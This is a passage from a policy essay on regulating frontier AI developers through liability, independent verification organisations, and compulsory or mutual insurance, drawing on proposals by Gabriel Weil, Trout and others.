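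Congress could protect IVOs from ruin without giving them full immunity. Germany caps an auditor's liability for harming a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. A similar cap for IVOs, with a duty to carry insurance up to that amount, would give victims some compensation and let insurers examine the IVOs' work. Capped liability would add little deterrence against rare catastrophes because an IVO, like a small assessor with limited assets, would pay for only a fraction of the damage. The arguments about insurance and new entrants don't justify protecting an IVO that knowingly falsifies a report, whether the victims lose their lives or their property.

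### What a certificate is worth in court

Some proposals limit developers' liability. The original version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits for harm. The stronger the protection, the more a developer gains from a lenient assessor.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. A strict assessor would certify it with probability 0.3 and a lenient one with probability 0.9. If a certificate blocks every claim, choosing the lenient assessor saves the developer an extra $60 million a year in expectation. If a certificate only helps its defense in court and reduces claim payments by 10%, the extra saving is $6 million. The developer then has a much weaker reason to seek out a lenient assessor, though the saving may still exceed the assessor's fee.

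A liability shield can also narrow a developer's safety work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in AI Frontiers that full liability rewards any cost-effective way of reducing risk, while a shield rewards only the measures needed to qualify for it. If the certification standard covered biological weapons thoroughly but hardly mentioned AI agents, a certified developer would have little financial reason to spend more on monitoring its agents.

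Fathom has also proposed a milder benefit. Its IVO plan would give certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" that they had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. Victims could still win by proving otherwise, but this would be hard if the developer held the evidence.

Connecticut chose a still weaker protection. A developer can use verification by an approved IVO as evidence in some private lawsuits, but not in state enforcement actions. The court decides how much weight to give that evidence. The victim's lawyers can ask which tests the IVO ran and who paid for them, so a certificate from a notoriously lenient IVO should carry less weight, whereas under a full shield it would protect the developer as much as any other valid certificate.

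Jurors may struggle to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, and they could give state approval too much weight. The exception for state enforcement limits this problem, because the attorney general can bring a case without overcoming an IVO's favorable report.

Connecticut's rule may not attract many developers. Verification is voluntary, so a developer might decide that a little helpful evidence isn't worth the expense of an assessment or the risk of a bad result.

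### Insurers that back their judgment with money

Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. Developers would remain liable for the harm they caused and would have to insure against it. The insurer would judge how risky a developer was and would pay the claims if it misjudged the risk.

Liability has to come before insurance, because if victims can't sue a developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and so no reason to care how safe the developer is. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance alone probably wouldn't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

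Insurance starts with underwriting, in which the insurer decides whether to cover a developer and on what terms. The insurer would consider the computing power used to train the developer's models, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely customers use the models. It could refuse coverage until the developer fixed a weakness.

The insurer then sets a price. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of coverage and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Expected claims are $20 million a year, and the insurer charges $30 million to cover them, its costs and the capital it must hold. If its assessor overlooked a problem and the true chance is 5%, expected claims are $50 million and the insurer loses at least $20 million a year on average. An IVO paid a flat fee would lose nothing from the same mistake.

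An insurer that can't tell how risky a developer is will charge a higher premium to be safe. The developer can lower that premium by giving the insurer more information, so it has a financial reason to cooperate with assessors.

The insurer also has to monitor the developer, since its money is at risk throughout the policy. Weil expects annual policies that cover the whole company instead of a single model. Ordinary updates would fall under the existing policy, but a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would lead the insurer to reconsider the terms.

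After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim and pays the victims up to the policy's limit. The developer would pay a deductible, so it would still have a reason to be careful. An insurer may refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms, such as by switching off a safeguard it had promised to use. This makes the terms easier to enforce but can leave victims with nothing, so under a compulsory policy the insurer would need to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

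The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. This is only partly true, because setting a sensible minimum requires some idea of how much harm a developer could do.

Insurers have funded safety testing before. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and rates how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers now pay for Underwriters Laboratories' tests, and Weil thinks this still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who bought it. AI may harm people who never bought it, so developers' customers have less reason to demand strict tests.

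### When insurers reduce risk and when they only price it

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company may take less care when someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed cases from many industries and concluded that insurance reduces harm when two conditions hold. Companies must already be taking too little care, for example because they couldn't pay for a disaster anyway, and insurers' efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard.

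Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance-related services for AI, though it didn't fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers in some industries have charged too little to gain market share, and that some have encouraged clients to treat compliance as a formality or hide information to avoid liability.

Workers' compensation is one case in which insurers helped make people safer. After American states made employers clearly liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Machinery and labor laws also improved over those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline. Factories had so many injuries each year that insurers could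 quickly see which precautions worked.

Cyber insurance is a closer analogy to AI, and its record is less encouraging. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written account of the mistakes might help someone sue. This lowered the chance of a payout but made another breach more likely. Trout thinks the only real remedy is laws that force companies to disclose incidents, since there is less to gain from hiding something that will have to be disclosed anyway. He also reports recent improvement, as cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication.

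Based on the experience of cyber insurance, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in a way that makes developers safer. An insurer can make a steady profit by charging according to a client's size and industry without knowing how careful the client is. Trout replies that even crude prices discourage risky activity, because a developer that expands pays more. Such pricing may slow developers down a little, but it doesn't reward the one with the best safeguards.

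Insurers may also be lenient with developers to win their business. In the earlier example, the insurer charged $30 million for a policy that cost it an average of $50 million. But it had a 77% chance of going five years without a claim, and the manager who sold the policy might collect bonuses for all five. A rival that charged the right price would lose the client in the meantime. The insurer eventually loses money from its mistake, which an IVO may never do, but the people who made the mistake may have left by then.

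### Losses beyond any policy

The insurer in the example cannot lose more than the policy's $1 billion limit. Suppose the developer's model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000. A new safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $50 million a year but save the insurer only $50,000, so the insurer has almost no financial reason to insist on it.

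Weil accepts this limit. He estimates that an AI catastrophe could cost as much as COVID-19, which cost the United States about $16 trillion, and limits his proposal to the "insurable layer" of harms that private capital can pay for. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public officials would monitor the extreme risks. Those officials would need the technical expertise that the insurance model was supposed to make unnecessary.

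He also argues that many precautions, such as better security and containment, reduce the risk of both ordinary accidents and catastrophes. He cites the July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of failures that could also lead to something far worse. His argument is plausible for theft and loss of control, but less so for biological weapons, because a model might never cause a small biological accident that would lead an insurer to demand better safeguards.

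Coverage could extend further if developers shared the largest losses. Owners of American nuclear plants already do this. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all the others must contribute. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar plan for frontier AI and argues that developers who might have to pay for a rival's catastrophe would monitor one another and share safety technology. But they would also have to reveal some of their secrets to rivals, and a careful small developer could go bankrupt because of a large one's mistake.

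Catastrophe bonds are another way to raise money for damages in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that the developer pay investors regular interest while a separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets. If a defined catastrophe occurred, that money would pay for the damage, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. Investors would still need someone to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

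Rare harms also leave insurers little data, though Trout points out that they have sometimes made good estimates anyway. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. But reactors change slowly, while an estimate for one AI model may be out of date when the next arrives a few months later.

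Insurers can partly make up for the missing data by testing AI models directly, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* also proposes copying an exercise from terrorism insurance, in which the US government describes an attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. This would estimate the damage from an AI catastrophe but not its probability, which is harder to estimate.

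### Who would sell the coverage

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box". Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face, even though those lawsuits concern harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

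In March 2026, a division of Munich Re began selling AI liability coverage to small and medium businesses, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The examples include water damage caused by a chatbot's bad instructions for installing an appliance. Insurers can price such claims because they are common and can afford to pay them because they are small, but these claims have little to do with frontier developers' largest risks. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities are growing faster than their reliability.

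If Congress required coverage that nobody sold, developers couldn't legally operate. Weil would regard an unaffordable premium as a sign that the developer should change course, but insurers might also refuse a careful developer because they didn't understand AI. The largest companies can set up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures its own parent, as Google and Microsoft already do. A captive provides no independent judgment, since the developer is both the insurer and the client. Companies that size could also pay a $1 billion claim from their own cash, so ordinary insurance would do little for their victims and would be useful mainly for the insurer's outside opinion.

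Trout therefore wants a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and bans captive insurers owned by a single company. He prefers one specialized insurer to several competing ones, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. If developers won't form one, the government could require insurers to create a shared pool.

| | Whose money is at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurer | Its shareholders' | May relax its terms to win one of a few clients |
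| Captive | The developer's own | No independence |
| Mutual | All member developers' | Members may agree to go easy on one another |
| Shared pool of insurers | Several insurers' | Higher premiums and more conflict with developers |

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared research. Developers would have reason to supervise one another because each would pay for the others' mistakes. With a single insurer, a developer also couldn't threaten to switch to a more lenient one.

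The weakness of a mutual is that its owners would be the companies it supervised, and they may all want cheap premiums and fast releases. No member would control the board alone, but six members with the same interest could control it together. They would be strict with each other only about losses large enough to worry them and small enough for the mutual to pay. Nuclear power, Trout's main precedent, has both a mutual and a shared pool, but it also has a powerful government regulator that inspects every plant.

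### Insurers as customers of accredited assessors

An insurer still needs someone to test the model. Weil says it could employ specialists itself or hire an independent firm. Most insurers have no experts on biological weapons or AI sabotage, and with so few clients they would have little reason to train their own. They are therefore more likely to buy assessments from independent firms than to do the testing themselves.

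*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't do their job until someone tells them which models their clients use and whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to check such things, so they priced risk without doing much to reduce it. CSIS expects the market's other problems to be easier to fix once insurers have this information. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* similarly says that insurers who can't model a risk accurately can't reward good behavior.

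An insurer is a better customer for an assessor than a developer is, because the insurer loses money if the assessment is too favorable. But the insurer has to choose the assessor itself, because a developer that picks the assessor and passes on the report can still shop for a good one. The insurer should also pay the assessor directly and see the findings before the developer can ask for changes.

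Accreditation would still matter even if insurers hired the assessors. An insurer wants accurate assessments of losses it might have to pay, but it has much less reason to assess catastrophes whose losses would far exceed the policy's limit. An accreditor could require assessors to test for those catastrophes too, even if the insurer wouldn't pay for the tests. It could also stop an insurer that was eager to win a developer's business from hiring a lenient assessor.

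Weil thinks Congress could connect insurance to the FRONTIER Act with a single amendment, since the bill already provides for licensed assessors and federal oversight. The amendment would need to give insurers access to the IVOs' full reports. As the bill stands, the public sees only redacted copies, and nobody can get the rest through a freedom-of-information request. Without that access, an insurer would have to price the policy from the redacted copies or whatever else the developer chose to share.
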